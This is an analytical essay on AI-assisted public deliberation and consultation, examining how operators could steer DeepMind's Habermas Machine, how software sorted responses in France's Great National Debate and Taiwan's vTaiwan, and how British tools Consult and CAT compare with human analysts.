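An operator would have the most influence over the question. In the experiments, the researchers wrote 175 sample questions, used a language model to generate 10,000 more from them, and removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments or unproductive discussion, which left about 5,500. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the participants had no say in any of this. He observes that the samples included a question about horoscopes but none about regulating big technology companies. He concedes that the machine could equally be used on questions that participants chose. A council or ministry would probably want to choose the questions itself, though, as it does in an ordinary consultation.

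Revel and Pénigaud point out that an operator could tell the Habermas Machine to highlight disagreement instead of consensus. A minister could ask for a statement of common ground when seeking a mandate, or one listing the points still in dispute when seeking a delay, and both might accurately describe the same opinions.

An operator could also influence the pool of candidates. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the original system had no mechanism for making the candidates diverse or representative. It only prevented the model from proposing exactly the same statement twice. Because the machine can produce different statements each time it runs, an operator could also keep running it until it produced a statement they wanted. If an official's preferred framing wins one run in ten, 22 runs, at a few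 seconds each, would give the official a 90% chance of getting it at least once.

Steering through the reward model would be harder to notice. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed strongly, so a reward model that misread some participants could do a lot of damage. The researchers warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. An operator who knew about such an error could leave it in place, even if it arose by accident. The researchers suggest showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

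The operator also decides what to publish. On asylum, an official could truthfully report that 51% of a representative group supported easier entry, or that 39% did before the discussion began. The first figure is arguably better, because people had thought about the question by then, but someone who sees only one figure can't tell how much the process shifted opinion.

Participants check some of this by ranking the finalists and criticising the winner, so a statement that plainly misrepresented them would probably do badly. But they can't rank statements they never see or change the question through their critiques.

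An operator could in principle use any of these routes. None of the 2024 experiments involved an operator who tried to steer the outcome, so they don't show how far a determined one could get or how often participants would notice. DeepMind released the questions and data, which lets other researchers check the published analysis. This provides a form of traceability for the experiments as a whole, but it wouldn't help a participant who wanted to know which opinions lay behind a particular sentence, because the procedure doesn't link sentences to opinions.

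### What the developers concede

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine's design assumes people state their views sincerely. Participants in an experiment have little reason not to. In a dispute over a real housing development, a resident who would accept 200 homes might write that she opposes any building, hoping for a compromise with fewer homes. Using rankings instead of scores limits one kind of exaggeration, since she can do no more against a statement than rank it last. But her exaggeration can still affect the result, because the first model also uses her written opinion to draft the candidate statements. Tessler and colleagues warn that people might learn to manipulate the system through repeated use, even without understanding how it works.

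They also don't know whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real, or whether trust in the machine could survive a political fight. These gaps are serious because a real consultation would include the officials who most want a favourable statement and the campaigners who most want to distort it, and the experiments included neither.

Scale is another difficulty, since the researchers tested groups of up to five, while a national consultation can draw tens of thousands of responses. With very large groups, a system designed to maximise endorsement might produce short, bland statements. The output would also become hard to check, because even with 1,000 opinions it is difficult to tell whether a statement includes views that nobody expressed.

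Tessler and colleagues propose dividing a thousand residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

But this gives whoever arranges the tables a new kind of influence, much like the power to draw electoral boundaries. Suppose a view prevails wherever it has a majority. With the right seating plan, it could determine the final statement with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters out of ten. That is 216 people, just under 22% of the residents. The Habermas Machine gives some weight to minorities, so its results wouldn't be quite this bad, and random seating would make such an arrangement very unlikely.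 But an operator who seated people by neighbourhood or occupation could come closer to it, perhaps unintentionally.

Even if a system could handle any number of opinions, people would still need time to write them and return for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that tries to remove this need by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine's statements are meant as proposals for people to criticise, amend and approve or reject, not as binding policies. This agrees with Revel and Pénigaud's case against binding use, and it allows post-rationalisation in the same way.

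### Whether agreement is the right target

The designers named the machine after Jürgen Habermas, citing his proposal that agreement will emerge in the public sphere when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Several critics think the designers misread him. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that Habermas saw consensus as one of the preconditions of discussion, not as the goal around which to organise it. People who argue in earnest have to suppose that they could convince one another, even if they never do.

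The philosopher Alessandro Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but doubts whether a machine should generate the consensus. He is concerned about what kind of agreement it produces, whose moral views it includes and what idea of rationality it is based on. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another. They may each approve of the final text without having worked out, alone or with anyone else, why the others believe what they do.

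This also matters for post-rationalisation, because officials have a reason to quote a statement that 90% of a group endorses, and vague statements are easier to endorse than specific ones. People divided over a new road might all agree that "transport should serve the whole community", and an official could cite it to justify either building the road or cancelling it.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground doesn't have to mean consensus on the substance. A statement can report that a group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which gives people an agenda for their next discussion. They also say that an AI mediator shouldn't force opinions into a single perspective. This is a fair answer about how the machine could be used. But the reward model predicts how much people will agree with a statement, so a candidate that describes a dispute sharply will win only if the members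 are expected to like it. To use the machine this way, developers would have to change what the reward model favours as well as the instructions to the model that writes the candidates.

Palomo Hernández adds that the participants don't really deliberate. Each person writes twice and ranks twice, always alone, and never has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. The developers think people may be franker in private, where no one can judge them or talk over them, but accept that this sacrifices the trust that can grow between people in a room. The critique round also lets participants respond to one another indirectly, and their views shifted in the experiments. Palomo Hernández therefore goes too far in saying that the machine treats people's preferences as formed outside the process.

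He also calls its approach to fairness utilitarian, arguing that it picks whatever maximises the group's average agreement. That objection fits the 2022 version, which averaged predicted scores, but the 2024 machine combines rankings instead.

### Bypassing parties, unions and movements

Oleart and Palomo Hernández object on more political grounds. They think AI tools worsen two faults that lottery-selected assemblies already have. Assemblies depoliticise public questions by treating conflicts of interest as problems that a well-designed discussion could solve. Assemblies also bypass the parties, trade unions, civil society groups and social movements through which people have traditionally put pressure on governments. The Habermas Machine lets citizens take part in politics without joining a group or meeting each other.

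In a dispute over rents, tenants can form a union, campaign, negotiate and threaten to vote against the council. If the council instead collects 5,000 private opinions and has a machine write a statement, it may learn more about what tenants want, but the tenants gain no way to make it listen. They don't know one another and can't organise a response if the council ignores them. If officials also came to regard the statement as a better guide to opinion than the tenants' union, the union would lose influence even though nobody had set out to weaken it. A useful consultation tool could contribute to gradual disempowerment in this way. No one has yet shown this happening with the Habermas Machine, which its makers have used only in experiments.

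The critics have seen similar problems in processes without an AI mediator. Between them, they observed two of the European Union's citizens' panels in 2023. Staff there recorded and categorised what people said, pooled the proposals from different groups and drew up the final list for the vote. In the panel on virtual worlds, the recommendations were very friendly to business. This suggests that AI isn't the main cause of these problems, since human organisers had the same opportunity to select what to include. But panel members can at least discuss their complaints with one another informally.

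One answer to the objection is that movements and parties could use the machine themselves. Tessler and colleagues mention drafting party platforms and helping neighbourhood associations and school boards as possible applications. A tenants' union that used it to agree on its demands would still exist afterwards, and its members could press for them. Another answer is that organised groups don't speak for everyone. Many tenants never join a union, and people with more time and money tend to dominate traditional consultations. An AI mediator might reach people whom existing organisations have missed.

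These answers seem right about particular uses of the machine, but the critics are more persuasive about what would happen if governments used it instead of talking to organised groups. Much depends on who commissions the process and whether anyone outside the government has the standing to object when officials misuse the result. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also doubt that Google should supply the tools for repairing public debate, since it is one of the companies that already shape it. DeepMind's own researchers list who should train and run such a system as an open question.

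### Can a mediator shape the opinions it reports?

Good deliberation changes minds, so a shift in opinion isn't suspicious in itself. It becomes a problem if the operator's choices produced it and the operator then presents the result as what the public thinks.

In the 2024 experiments, groups moved closer together after reading the machine's statements, but not after reading one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues take this as evidence that mediation works, which it is, but it also shows that the text of the statement influenced people. Human mediators had a similar effect in the rounds where the group preferred their statement, so anyone who writes the statement has some influence, not just the machine.

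To look for bias in the virtual assembly, the researchers checked whether opinion moved further towards "agree" in groups where more of the statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring about accidental bias but less informative about deliberate bias, because nobody had slanted the statements on purpose. A better test of deliberate bias would secretly instruct the machine to lean one way in some groups and compare their opinions with those of other groups.

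Without such a test, the nearest evidence comes from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes in the main study, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it about 13 points more. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In another study, the AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

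The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A Habermas Machine statement has about 126 words and can't respond to readers, so it is probably much less persuasive than these chatbots, even if someone slanted it.

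A mediator also has no instruction to change anyone's mind unless someone adds one. A hidden slant in a consultation could still do harm, because everyone taking part is asked to concentrate on the subject, and a shift of a few points would matter on a closely divided question.

Telling people they are dealing with a machine may not protect them much. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw, before the conversation, a notice disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. The notice reduced persuasion by at least two points on each of the 60 policy issues, while a simple label had only a small effect. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they could not have known from this whether its instructions were slanted.

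Surveys before and after the discussion could also miss some of the AI's influence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but the approaches that changed attitudes most weren't generally the ones that produced the most signatures. DeepMind's researchers asked people for their views immediately after the sessions and didn't measure whether the new opinions lasted or whether anyone acted on them.

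## National consultations in France and Taiwan

Taiwan's government began using software to sort public opinion in 2015, and France's did so in 2019, years before today's language models existed. Both were responding to mass protests. President Emmanuel Macron promised the French that he would listen, while a Taiwanese minister promised that the government would act on points of broad agreement or explain why it couldn't.

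### France's Great National Debate

The yellow vest movement began in late 2018 as a protest against a fuel tax and soon took up wider complaints about living costs and unfair taxation. After nine weeks of protests, Macron opened a national debate with a letter to the French. According to BreakingNews.ie's *Macron letter bids to quell French yellow vest anger* (2019), he listed more than 30 questions and said that no topic was off limits. But he ruled out restoring the wealth tax on households with assets above €1.3 million. Many protesters wanted this tax back after his government replaced it with a narrower one on property. A Reuters report, republished as the World Economic Forum's *Dear France... President Emmanuel Macron writes an open letter* (2019), said he pledged to listen to new ideas while sticking to his core economic agenda.

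The government proposed four themes: taxation, the organisation of the state and public services, the ecological transition, and democracy. According to the official guidance in Ville de Volvic's *Le grand débat national*, people could also raise any other subject of general interest. A member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, called out "And the wealth tax?" when the junior minister Emmanuelle Wargon told the chamber that the four themes were very open.

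Some of the framing suited the government. In his letter, Macron asked people which taxes he should lower, which takes for granted that some should fall. One of the Grand débat national's four official questionnaires, *Démocratie et citoyenneté*, introduced immigration by describing the aims of the government's 2018 law.

A group of protesters set up a rival site, the Vrai Débat ("True Debate"), using software from the same company. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025) compares the two sites. The official one gave people no way to debate with one another and didn't show which proposals were popular, so someone who asked for the wealth tax couldn't easily find out how many others agreed. The protesters' site covered eight themes, let people argue and vote, and ranked the proposals.

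Édouard Philippe (2019), then prime minister, told parliament that more than 1.5 million people had expressed their views and that mayors had organised over half of the roughly 10,000 local meetings.

### How software sorted five million answers

The polling firm OpinionWay analysed the online responses. According to the ESOMAR Foundation, there were 1,363,852 contributions containing more than five million written answers, and OpinionWay had two and a half weeks to deliver its results. The think tank Institut Montaigne explains that OpinionWay passed the text to Qwam, whose software extracted words and concepts using a predefined list of terms. Staff at both firms then reviewed the output.

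The French government told the Assemblée nationale in a written answer that the analysis relied on human intelligence assisted by software, not on AI, but the official note on methods mentioned deep learning. *For more transparency in the automatic analysis of public consultations* (Bellet, Denis and colleagues, 2021) quotes the note and reports that it was almost the only public information about how the analysis worked.

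The questionnaire had 52 multiple-choice questions and 78 open ones. For each open question, the official summary listed categories of answer and gave a percentage for each. Bellet and colleagues tried to reproduce these percentages. They kept the official categories and used four standard methods of turning text into numbers to measure how close each answer was to each category. None of the methods came close to the official results, and their results also differed from one another. On a question about whom people trusted to represent them, the share of answers assigned to "civil society" ranged from 4.4% to 31.6%, while the official figure was 1.4%.

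These alternative figures aren't necessarily better, since the method often put one answer into several categories. The researchers' manual checks are more convincing. On a question about who should offer people certain environmentally friendly alternatives, the official summary put 43.4% of answers under "public actors". The researchers classified the answers by hand and put 54.5% there, a difference of around 15,000 answers. They also found about 7,000 people who thought individuals should find the alternatives themselves. The official summary had no category for this view, though it had categories for less common ones.

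Even when the count is correct, a minister could accurately quote very different levels of support. Another question asked how to represent different political views better. The summary reported that 42% of responses favoured proportional representation, but 31.5% of the responses were blank and the firms had labelled another 20% too rare or impossible to classify. Support was 61% without the blanks, and about 87% among the answers that the firms managed to classify.

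Bellet and colleagues complain that nobody could check the firms' work for bias, though they don't accuse the firms of it. The minister for digital affairs had promised to publish all the data and methods, but the firms never released the category they had assigned to each answer. A participant therefore couldn't find out how the firms had counted her views or ask them to correct a mistake. The government did publish the contributions, so others could analyse them independently. In *Méthodologie d'une analyse du Grand Débat National*, for example, Bégel and Vizier (2021) documented a partly automated analysis, including how they had handled duplicate answers.

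Many people wrote their complaints by hand in books at their town halls. The national library and a contractor scanned the books and converted them to text with handwriting recognition, and other firms then classified the text. The originals went to local archives, where few people read them. In March 2025 the Assemblée nationale was still calling on the government to publish them.

### Had Macron already decided?

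On 25 April 2019 Macron announced an income tax cut of about €5 billion. He also restored the link between inflation and pensions below €2,000 a month and promised a citizens' assembly of 150 people, which later worked on climate policy. He again refused to bring back the wealth tax.

Macron had clearly made his decision on the wealth tax before the consultation, because he announced it in his opening letter. This wasn't post-rationalisation, since he was open about the decision and didn't present his refusal as something the public had asked for. Critics could still fairly object that he restricted the question.

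The income tax cut looks more like post-rationalisation. In his closing speech, *Restitution du Grand débat national*, Philippe (2019) concluded that the debate pointed towards cutting taxes, and cutting them faster. The government already favoured lower taxes and had asked people which ones to lower. Answers to that question can't show whether people would have preferred better public services. Participants had also chosen to take part, so they may not have been representative of the population.

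The pension decision counts against the charge, because it partly restored the link to inflation that the government had weakened in its most recent budget. But it isn't clear that the debate caused the change. Macron had already made expensive concessions in December 2018, before the debate began, so he may have been responding to the protests.

The government answered that it had excluded no subject and that what people had said placed it under an obligation. Philippe also noted that nearly all the parties had taken part, including those that were sceptical at first. Macron's defenders could add that he had won an election after promising to reform the wealth tax, and that a self-selected group of respondents had no right to overrule the voters. This is a good reason to keep the reform, but also a reason not to suggest that everything was open to debate.

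The evidence therefore shows that Macron fixed part of his economic policy in advance and that the government then read some of the answers as support for it. Many protesters made a broader charge. To show that Macron had also settled the April measures beforehand, critics would need evidence such as a draft dated before the results arrived.

### How Polis finds agreement

In 2014 students in Taiwan's Sunflower Movement occupied parliament for 22 days in protest at a trade deal with China. Liz Barry's *vTaiwan* (2016) reports that in December of that year the minister Jaclyn Tsai asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. In return, she offered to bind government decisions to the result.

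The process they developed, vTaiwan, was somewhere between binding and advisory. Ministries had to answer questions within seven days. At the end, the government would act on each point of consensus or explain why it wasn't yet feasible. Volunteers ran the discussions, and from 2015 they used Polis to look for consensus.

Polis treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, such as 1 for agree, –1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It finds the patterns that best account for the differences between rows, uses them to place people on a two-dimensional map, and groups people who are close together.

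| Voter | Legalise Uber | Suspend Uber | Require insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 2 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 3 | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 4 | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
| 5 | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
| 6 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| 7 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| 8 | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

Voters 1 to 6 form one group, and voters 7 and 8 form another. To find statements with support across groups, Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Legalising Uber has the most support overall, at 75%, but it scores zero because nobody in the second group agrees. Suspending Uber also scores zero. Requiring insurance has only 62.5% support overall, but half of the first group and all of the second agree, so it scores 0.5 and comes first. (The real software adjusts the rates slightly, so its scores never quite reach zero.)

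This aggregation rule doesn't depend on the size of the groups. Another thousand people who voted exactly like voter 1 wouldn't help legalisation, which makes the system hard to flood. Audrey Tang, a g0v member who later became digital minister, has said that officials respond only to statements that have approval across all the groups.

The result depends on how many groups the software draws. If it separated voters 1 to 3 from voters 4 to 6, nobody in the latter group would support insurance, and that statement would also score zero. The rule also tends to remove the most divisive question. In the example, the voters can agree on insurance, but the government still has to decide whether Uber may operate.

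### From the Uber poll to a regulation

In the summer of 2015, vTaiwan asked whether UberX, "which provides different choices and experiences", needed to follow the same laws as taxi companies. In *Sorting a Public?*, a study of the month of voting that followed, Moats and Tseng argue that the question's yes-or-no form already encouraged people to divide into two camps. The description of UberX also sounds rather promotional.

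Before voting officially opened, a moderator entered ten statements, including that Uber should pay local tax and that its drivers should have insurance. The moderator also removed or rewrote some participants' comments. Four of the deleted comments criticised the government for letting Uber operate illegally. Moats and Tseng think the moderator may have deleted them for being too long. A shorter comment, probably written by the moderator, addressed a similar issue and added that citizens didn't need to express opinions on it. By the end, this comment had more negative votes than any other.

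The 1,737 participants cast 47,539 votes on 196 comments, about 14% of the votes they could have cast. Polis put them into four groups on the first official day, three on the second and two by the third. Moats and Tseng believe that this final division into supporters and opponents of Uber hid more varied opinions. But their own maps used only the positive votes, which may have made the participants look less divided than they were.

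Several statements won wide support. Carl Miller's BBC report, republished as *We dream of a consensus-based politics* (2019), mentions one with 95% approval that called on the government to use Uber's arrival to make taxi companies improve their service. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, the points of consensus helped set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August, which the organisers streamed live.

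The government then pledged to ratify a set of rules. According to Barry, app-based taxis could operate without yellow paint if they didn't undercut metered fares, and they had to report each ride for tax and show passengers the driver's identity and an estimated fare. Tang states the first rule more broadly, saying that private cars dispatched through a platform should be legal, so even sympathetic accounts differ on what the government had accepted. Tang dates the ratification to August 2016 and says that everyone had expected it.

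The dispute continued, and by December 2016 an amended law allowed officials to order businesses like Uber to suspend operations or close (Taipei Times, 2016). The transport ministry wanted Uber to accept regulation, pay tax and buy insurance. Uber left Taiwan for two months in early 2017, then returned, working with licensed car rental companies. In 2019 the ministry proposed that rental companies charge by the hour or day and that their cars return to the garage after each trip. About 5,000 Uber drivers protested, and a commentary in Taipei Times (2019) argued that the proposal's unstated purpose was to exclude Uber and protect taxi companies.

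Officials' views may have shaped the consensus. Two of the ministry's three demands in 2016, on tax and insurance, matched statements the moderator had entered before official voting began. But these were obvious concerns about any unlicensed taxi service, and participants could have voted the statements down. A clearer problem is that the consultation helped produce a regulation but didn't stop the ministry from tightening the rules against Uber three years later.

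### A stalled case and vTaiwan's record

Supporters also describe vTaiwan's consultation on online alcohol sales as a success. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that the finance ministry had decided to legalise these sales about four years before the question reached vTaiwan. Alcohol merchants, online shops and groups worried about children buying alcohol had been unable to agree on the rules. The public was therefore helping to work out how to carry out a decision the ministry had already made. This can be a reasonable use of a consultation, provided the ministry is open about it.

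PDIS's *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, on a Taiwanese government website, says that hundreds of people came up with new regulations within a few weeks. The participants broke a deadlock among themselves and produced proposals, but political obstacles to changing the law remained, and Taiwan went on banning online alcohol sales for years.

Sources differ on how much legislation vTaiwan has led to. *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, from *Plurality*, a book that Tang co-wrote, says that the platform considered 28 issues and that 80% of them, or about 22, led to legislative action. Reasons to be Cheerful, an online magazine, counts around a dozen laws and regulations. "Legislative action" may include bills that never passed, which could explain the higher figure.

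The 80% figure also has a selection problem. According to Participedia, a database of participatory projects, an issue generally needed a government sponsor or official approval before vTaiwan would take it up. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, says the government could refuse to discuss a subject on vTaiwan. If ministries mostly sponsored issues on which they already wanted to act, a high success rate does not show how much the public influenced them.

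In July 2016 Taiwan's premier said that all substantial national issues should go through a process like vTaiwan. By 2020 the number of cases hadn't changed much, Tang said in an interview (archive.tw, 2020). A similar network inside the government had handled 60 cases, mostly with career civil servants as facilitators. vTaiwan now depends entirely on volunteers, and the government has no obligation to consider its results, according to Doughnut Economics Action Lab's *Taiwan’s digital and participatory democracy*. *vTaiwan*, from the Computational Democracy Project (the organisation behind Polis), still describes participation by the relevant agencies as mandatory, but this seems to be a confusion with the government's internal network.

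### Selective uptake without AI

Officials can choose the proposals they like without software. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) followed what happened to proposals from 39 participatory processes that took place between 2007 and 2011 in 25 municipalities in the Spanish regions of Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. They sampled up to 20 proposals from each process, examined official records and carried out 162 interviews. They discarded cases where important informants contradicted each other, which left 571 proposals.

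Local authorities fully implemented 36% of the proposals, modified or partly implemented about another third, and rejected or abandoned the rest. Many critics of public participation would expect a worse record, but the authorities' choice of proposals was far from random. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each factor on that choice, holding the others constant.

| Proposal | Chance of full implementation |
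|---|---|
| Both politicians and civil servants fully supported it | 46% |
| One or neither did | 17% |
| Low cost | 49% |
| High cost | 24% |
| Fitted existing policy | 42% |
| Challenged existing policy | 26% |

The town's size, wealth and previous experience of public participation made no significant difference. Font and colleagues conclude that authorities listened selectively and would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals even if the public had not asked for them.

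Some of these choices were surely sensible, since a council with little money has good reason to prefer cheap proposals. The effect of official support may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers did their fieldwork at least three years after the processes, and officials might remember supporting whichever proposals they eventually carried out. The true implementation rate may be lower than 36%, because badly organised processes often left no records. Most of the proposals were small, and the pattern could differ for a national dispute over tax.

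The study measures selective uptake, which isn't the same as post-rationalisation. A council that adopts only the proposals it already liked hasn't misled anyone unless it also claims that the public persuaded it. But the Spanish councils could have made that claim without any AI, because a typical process produced dozens of proposals and most councils could find a few they already agreed with. AI analysis of the kind that British officials now use wouldn't change a council's reasons for choosing selectively, but it could make the search faster and hide the rejected proposals inside a summary.

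### What a prior commitment changed

The Spanish study also suggests that participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend money that the authority has usually set aside in advance, can reduce selective uptake. Proposals from participatory budgeting had a 51% chance of full implementation and a 19% chance of rejection, compared with 30% and 36% for proposals from other processes. Once a council has given up control of the money, it has less to gain from ignoring the residents' choice. Participants also often help oversee the work. The commitment may not explain the whole difference, because councils that agree to participatory budgeting may already be more willing to listen.

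Tsai's promise in Taiwan was weaker because ministries could still refuse, but they had to say which points they refused and why. Anyone could read the transcripts of the public meetings, and according to Tang, the companies and other participants were also held to what they had said in those meetings. In France, Macron and his ministers could choose which of the five million answers to mention.

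A promise to act on public agreement is only useful if outsiders can tell what the public agreed on. If Macron had made the same promise as Tsai, OpinionWay and Qwam would have decided in practice what counted as agreement, and nobody could have repeated their analysis. With Polis, a data scientist used the votes from the Uber consultation to recalculate the groups for each day. Someone who doubted that a statement had support across the groups could check it.

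Even so, Tsai's promise covered only the issues that ministries had agreed to discuss and the statements that people broadly agreed on. The government was still free to decide the most divisive questions, and the promise didn't bind the officials who rewrote the Uber rules in 2019.

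## How British officials use AI to read consultation responses

British officials use language models to sort free-text answers into themes and count them, much as OpinionWay and Qwam did in France. They have two main tools. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), developed Consult, which is part of a suite of civil service AI tools called Humphrey. The Department for Transport developed the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute.

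The government wants to use AI to save time and money. It runs about 500 consultations a year, and DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* estimates that analysing them takes 75,000 days of staff time and costs £20 million. The government's better argument is that the software processes every response, whereas departments sometimes analyse only a sample when a consultation attracts a huge number. The software also makes fewer careless mistakes than people do. DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's official transparency record, reports that two policy advisers who took part in an early test skipped answers, misplaced labels or misapplied the method in 29 of 1,200 cases.

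The Department for Transport had used CAT on about 200,000 responses by December 2025. Consult is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* described tests on a small number of live consultations and plans for a wider release in 2027.

### How the tools turn answers into themes

Consult sends a chain of prompts to a language model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o when DSIT published the record in May 2025. The model first adds background information to the consultation question. It then labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, lists the topics raised in each batch of answers, merges similar topics and rewrites them in neutral language. Finally, it assigns topics to each answer and gives a reason for each choice. Officials can edit any of this.

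CAT has a similar design but gives people a more formal role. Several models, or several runs of one model, read the responses in different random orders and list themes independently. Another model merges the lists. The tool also looks for "golden insights", rare points that might matter for policy. Officials then read a random sample of responses and reword, merge, split, add or delete themes, writing a comment to justify each decision. Next, the models record which of the approved themes each response mentions. Finally, officials write the report and read more responses to find suitable quotations.

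CAT assigns themes by a majority vote between models. If three models each made independent mistakes in 10% of cases, the majority would be wrong in only 2.8%. In practice the benefit is probably smaller, because the first version of CAT used only Google's Gemini models, which are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The developers hoped to flag doubtful cases by measuring how confident the models were, but the models were almost completely confident even when human reviewers thought they were wrong.

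Officials could influence the result most easily when they review the themes, because this happens before the count. The Department for Transport lets reviewers, some of whom are policy officials, remove themes that they consider "unimportant from a policy perspective". If they delete a theme, the models don't check responses for it, so it gets no percentage and an outsider can't tell that anyone raised it. Most deletions are probably harmless, since reviewers often remove duplicates. But a team that had already settled on a policy could remove an awkward objection and justify it by calling the objection unimportant to policy.

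The public seems to want human oversight and a record of how people exercise it. For its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), the innovation charity Nesta had 144 people discuss Consult in small groups. Two-thirds thought the tool would benefit consultations, and 85% called human oversight a necessary safeguard. Nesta advised organisations to keep clear records of how they chose the themes.

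### How closely the tools match human analysts

Most of the evaluations use recall, precision and the F1 score. Recall is the share of a human coder's themes that the software also finds, and precision is the share of the software's themes that match the coder's. If the coder finds four themes in a response and the software assigns five, three of which match, recall is 0.75 and precision is 0.6. The F1 score is twice the product of these numbers divided by their sum, which comes to 0.67. A perfect match scores 1.

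The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) contains two kinds of test. In the blind tests, people and the software analysed the same responses separately. In the live tests, officials saw the software's work and corrected it.

| Task | Test | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding themes | Blind | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Finding themes | Live | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
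| Assigning themes to responses | Blind | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Assigning themes to responses | Live | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The live scores probably overstate how well the software performs. People who start from an existing answer tend to stay close to it, a problem acknowledged in the evaluation. And if the software and the reviewers both miss a theme, the test doesn't count it as an error. In the blind tests, CAT missed 41 of the 165 themes people had found, and half of its own themes matched nothing on the human list. Some of the unmatched themes may have been real ones that people had overlooked and others inventions, but the test couldn't distinguish between them.

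Human coders disagree with one another too, so perfect agreement isn't a sensible target. The department compared coders using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Across ten questions, kappa was 0.56 between CAT and human coders and 0.52 among the human coders themselves. This is encouraging, but most of the human coders were crowd workers. The only blind comparison with the department's own researchers covered 50 responses about transport strategy. The two researchers agreed with each other more (0.77) than CAT agreed with the human coding (0.60).

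The evidence on Consult is also mixed. In the early test, its choice of themes matched a senior adviser's 62% of the time, compared with 70 to 73% for the two human coders. In the first live trial, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, staff manually reviewed all 2,000 responses, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). Consult's F1 score was 0.76, and reviewers changed nothing in 60% of cases. But they spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, which suggests that many were approving the software's answer more than working out their own.

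The government's boldest claims are about a review of the water industry. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a press release from October 2025, says that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish pace, they could have checked about 3,400 responses in that time, or 7% of the total.

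The press release adds that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because it had two chances to match. If a third group of experts agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, and all three agreed on 35% of the answers, the third group would match at least one of the others on 75% of them (55 plus 55, minus the 35 counted twice). The F1 scores in the notes to the press release are a fairer comparison, and they show a much smaller lead for Consult. It scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

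Testing the steps separately can also hide errors that build up from one step to the next. In CAT's blind test of assigning themes, people had written the themes. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by John Francis and colleagues in which language models both found and assigned the themes. The best F1 score against an entirely human analysis was 0.45, because a model can't assign a theme it failed to find. Newer models would probably do better, and in CAT human reviewers can add missing themes before the count.

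CAT gives officials a margin of error for each percentage, which could make the figures look more reliable than they are. It calculates the margin by repeatedly drawing random samples from the responses and recounting the themes. This shows how much the figure might vary with a different set of respondents, but doesn't account for models assigning the wrong theme. The department's consultation on driving test bookings received an average of 25,600 answers per question, so a theme found in 20% of answers would have a margin of only about half a percentage point. Yet in the blind tests, human coders had not assigned 29% of the themes that CAT did.

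### Rare views and unusual language

Human review offers less protection to rare views than to common ones. The Department for Transport's calculator estimates how many responses officials need to read to be about 95% sure of seeing every main theme. In its example, with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, they need to read 120. But the calculation assumes that each theme appears in at least 5% of responses. If only 50 of the 5,000 people raise a point, the chance that the sample misses it is about 30% (0.99^120). If 25 people raise it, the chance is about 55%.

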